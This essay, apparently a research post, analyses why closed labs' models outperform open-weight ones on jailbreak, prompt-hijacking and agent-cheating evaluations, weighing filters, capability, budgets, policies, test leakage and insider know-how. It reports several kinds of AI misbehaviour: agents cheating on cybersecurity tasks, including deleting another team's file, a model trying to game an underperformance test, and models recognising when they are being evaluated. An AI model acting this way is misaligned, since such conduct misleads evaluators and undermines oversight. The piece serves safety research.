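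Filters probably do not explain the whole gap in 2025. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the American comparison models included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. If gpt-oss was one of four models behind the 8% average, its own rate was at most 32%, even if the other three never complied. DeepSeek's model answered 94%, so the two downloadable models would differ by at least 62 points, and that difference would have to come from the models themselves.

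Filters are also unlikely to explain much of the difference in cheating, because a classifier trained to detect questions about weapons would not flag an agent deleting another team's file.

### Larger base models

Closed models are usually more capable than open ones, and a more capable model might be better at recognizing harmful requests. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading models in April 2026. The best way to isolate the effect of capability would be to apply one safety recipe to base models of different sizes. Reflection's comparison of two model sizes came close to this test. The larger model made fewer needless refusals but was no more reliable at refusing harmful requests.

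Comparing finished models of similar ability is less precise but easier. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) gave four closed models multiple-choice questions on chemistry relevant to weapons, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a weapon might make. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 each answered 70% to 75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the requests and o1 with less than 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered fewer questions correctly than either OpenAI model, but each also complied with less than 15% of the requests.

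Capability therefore does not determine how often a model refuses. The o1 result is also relevant to know-how because OpenAI trained o1 with deliberative alignment, a method it has published. OpenAI sold o1 and GPT-4o at the same time, so GPT-4o's weakness can't have come from OpenAI not knowing how to make a model refuse. However, o1 also reasoned before answering, which may explain some of the difference.

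The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found no relationship between capability and cheating, according to CyberScoop. UK AISI ran each model 475 times on cybersecurity tasks and counted any banned or out-of-scope shortcut as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates for three successive OpenAI models: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 475 runs each, those differences could easily be chance, so they don't clearly show that cheating rose or fell as the models became more capable.

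Size may matter more for fully open models. The largest Olmo 3 has 32 billion parameters, far fewer than leading open-weight models, and no group has published a complete safety recipe together with a model as capable as the best closed ones. A poor result for Olmo 3 against Claude would therefore be weak evidence about the quality of Ai2's safety training.

### Money, and what companies spend it on

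Closed laboratories can pay large numbers of people to attack their models and label the results. In November 2026, 4,508 people in Gray Swan's public competitions made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times. A developer with that many successful attacks on its own model could train on them, while a university might have only a few hundred.

The hardest model to break, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, failed in 0.3% of attempts. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, at 11.4%. If $p$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

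$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

After ten attempts, that gives about 3% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 70% for Nemotron, and after 100, 26% and almost 100%. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures, but a small difference per attempt can become a large one over repeated attempts.

No published study has isolated the effect of money, which would require giving two teams the same model and methods but different budgets for attacks and labels. The available comparisons suggest that a company's wealth is a poor predictor of model safety, since NVIDIA, Google and xAI could all pay for more red-teaming. Gray Swan has paid just over $1 million in prizes across 19 competitions, a trivial sum for NVIDIA.

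A rich company's weak result probably reflects its priorities more than its resources. NVIDIA might care more about speed and coding ability in a model that others will modify anyway. Open-weight developers also have less reason to invest in refusals that users can remove. Some publish little evidence of safety testing. According to CAISI, Z.ai reported no results of its own for cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards when it released GLM-5.2. Bowen and colleagues found in 2025 that Alibaba had published only basic safety tests for Qwen 2.5.

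The cleanest way to test whether priorities explain the gap is to change a developer's effort while its knowledge stays the same. Anthropic did roughly this when it trained Hacker-Opus on hackable tasks. The model became far less safe, even though the people training it knew everything Anthropic knew. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, which is consistent with the same explanation. But Flash is a cheaper line of models, and Google may have learned something new between the two releases.

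GLM-5.2 is the best counterexample among open-weight models. It resisted every public hijacking attack, so a developer outside the leading American laboratories can build fairly strong defences. Z.ai has not explained how it built them. The US and Anthropic have accused Z.ai of large-scale copying from Claude, so some of GLM-5.2's safety behaviour may have come from Claude, but neither listed resistance to hijacking among the things Z.ai sought.

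### Different rules

Developers may have wanted their models to give some of the answers that tests count as unsafe. CAISI's biology test counts full compliance with a sensitive question as a failure, even if the answer is wrong. A developer that allows detailed discussion of pathogens would do badly on this test even if its training worked as intended. GLM-5.2 refused openly malicious cyber requests but never refused to develop an exploit when the task did not mention a malicious purpose. Z.ai might have decided to allow this because security professionals write exploits too, or it might not have considered the problem.

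Testers could separate the two possibilities by scoring each model twice, once against its developer's written policy and once against a common standard. If GLM-5.2 followed its own policy 98% of the time and still failed CAISI's test, the gap would come from the policy. This method only works for developers with a detailed public policy, which many open-weight developers lack. CAISI's safeguard tests also don't include harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, so a company could score well with a model that refuses more harmless requests than its competitors would tolerate.

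Differences in company policy are a weaker explanation for the 2025 jailbreak results, because those requests were overtly malicious. They also don't explain an agent deleting another team's file, which no company is likely to want. But agents can misunderstand less obvious limits. When UK AISI asked models about shortcuts they had taken, the models often described these as allowed, possibly because they had misread the rules.

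In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three different prompts. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% with the ordinary prompt to 8.5% with one that listed the banned behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Anyone can copy that instruction without training data or a secret method. However, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning. Before attributing a cheating gap to training, testers should check how much of it remains when every agent has explicit rules.

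### Tests that leaked into training

A model may also look safer because its developer trained it on the test questions. Both CAISI and Gray Swan keep their own safety questions private, which makes simple memorization unlikely. But many of CAISI's jailbreaks and hijacking attacks are public, so any developer could have trained on them.

Comparing public attacks with newly written ones would reveal this kind of training. GLM-5.2 resisted all the public hijacking attacks, but CAISI's automated attacker, which adapts its attacks to each model, succeeded against it sooner than against the American models. This could be because Z.ai trained on public attacks while the American companies used a wider range. But the automated attacks were harder, so the same result could appear if GLM-5.2 were simply somewhat less robust.

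Companies can also become familiar with a tester's methods without seeing its questions. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers, according to Faisal. A customer could learn what kinds of attack to expect. Gray Swan could check for this by comparing customers with non-customers, or by having another group write some of the scenarios.

Models also sometimes recognize that they are being tested. Forkast reports that in one of Apollo Research's tests for deliberate underperformance, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game the evaluation but often guessed wrong about what it measured. A model that guessed better could appear safer than it is in ordinary use. Closed models' good scores therefore don't necessarily show that their safety training is better, even when the test questions are private.

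### What insiders know

People with inside knowledge of AI companies can give more direct evidence. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI*, a post by Buck and Anders for the safety group Redwood Research, compares inside information to advance knowledge. Buck, a well-connected outsider, guesses that access to one company's private information would help him about as much as knowing now everything he will learn over the next 2.5 months. The median answer from the company staff he asked was similar.

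Buck thinks there are few secrets in algorithms and model design, partly because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. But, as the post acknowledges, open-weight developers may be further behind in methods than their models' abilities suggest if they trained on closed models' answers.

He thinks alignment training and misuse prevention are the most important subjects on which employees know much more than outsiders. He gives character training as an example, since the public knows very little about how leading companies do it. He would also like to know how laboratories combine safety training with the RL that makes models more capable, which is where the two are hardest to separate.

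The estimate of 2.5 months is therefore less reassuring about safety recipes than it sounds. It is an average over many subjects, and it measures how useful the information would be to a safety researcher, not how much it would improve a model. Waiting also helps only if the information eventually comes out, and a company may never publish its data mixture. But some employees told Buck that what they had learned inside changed their view of the risks only moderately, and others said it changed little, so it seems unlikely that they are withholding a complete solution.

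Outside researchers also suspect that unpublished details matter. Casper and colleagues describe studies in which filtering dangerous biology out of a model's pretraining data greatly reduced what it knew about the subject, and another in which a version of the same idea did not work on gpt-oss. They suggest that the result may depend on how developers filter the data. Model cards often omit how much data the developer removed and how much computing power it used, so outsiders have trouble working out why one attempt succeeded and another failed. Small lessons about how to make a published idea work are the most believable kind of secret know-how.

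### How much of the gap is left

Secret know-how probably accounts for a small part of the gap in refusals of harmful requests. Filters alone can produce a difference as large as the one CAISI found in 2025. Published methods also work at least in part when outsiders rebuild them, as Pathmanathan and Huang did with deliberative alignment. The other advantages of closed laboratories are mostly more attack data and more reason to use it. Some of that data is hard to replace, but another company with enough money could collect its own.

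Know-how could explain much more of the difference in agents' cheating, where filters help less and wealthy developers have not always done well. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least in Gray Swan's test, and UK AISI's researchers trace cheating to training and alignment techniques. If OpenAI has found a particularly good method, it may be quite new. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested before, Forkast reports. Gray Swan used different tasks, so the 0.8% cheating rate it found for GPT-6.2 Astra does not prove a sudden improvement, but OpenAI evidently had not solved the problem long before that.

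Even here, effort is a plausible alternative explanation to know-how. A company can inspect thousands of training tasks for flaws, repair them and penalize the shortcuts it finds without discovering anything its competitors don't know. The repaired tasks are valuable because they took expensive work to produce.

An experiment could settle this by having two teams train the same strong open-weight base model. One team would get only published methods and a large budget for attack data and repaired tasks. The other would get the same methods and budget, plus advice from people who had trained a leading closed model. If both models did equally well on private tests with no filters, the closed laboratories' advantage would be mostly money and effort. If the second team's model did clearly better, the difference would be the first good measurement of the laboratories' unpublished knowledge.
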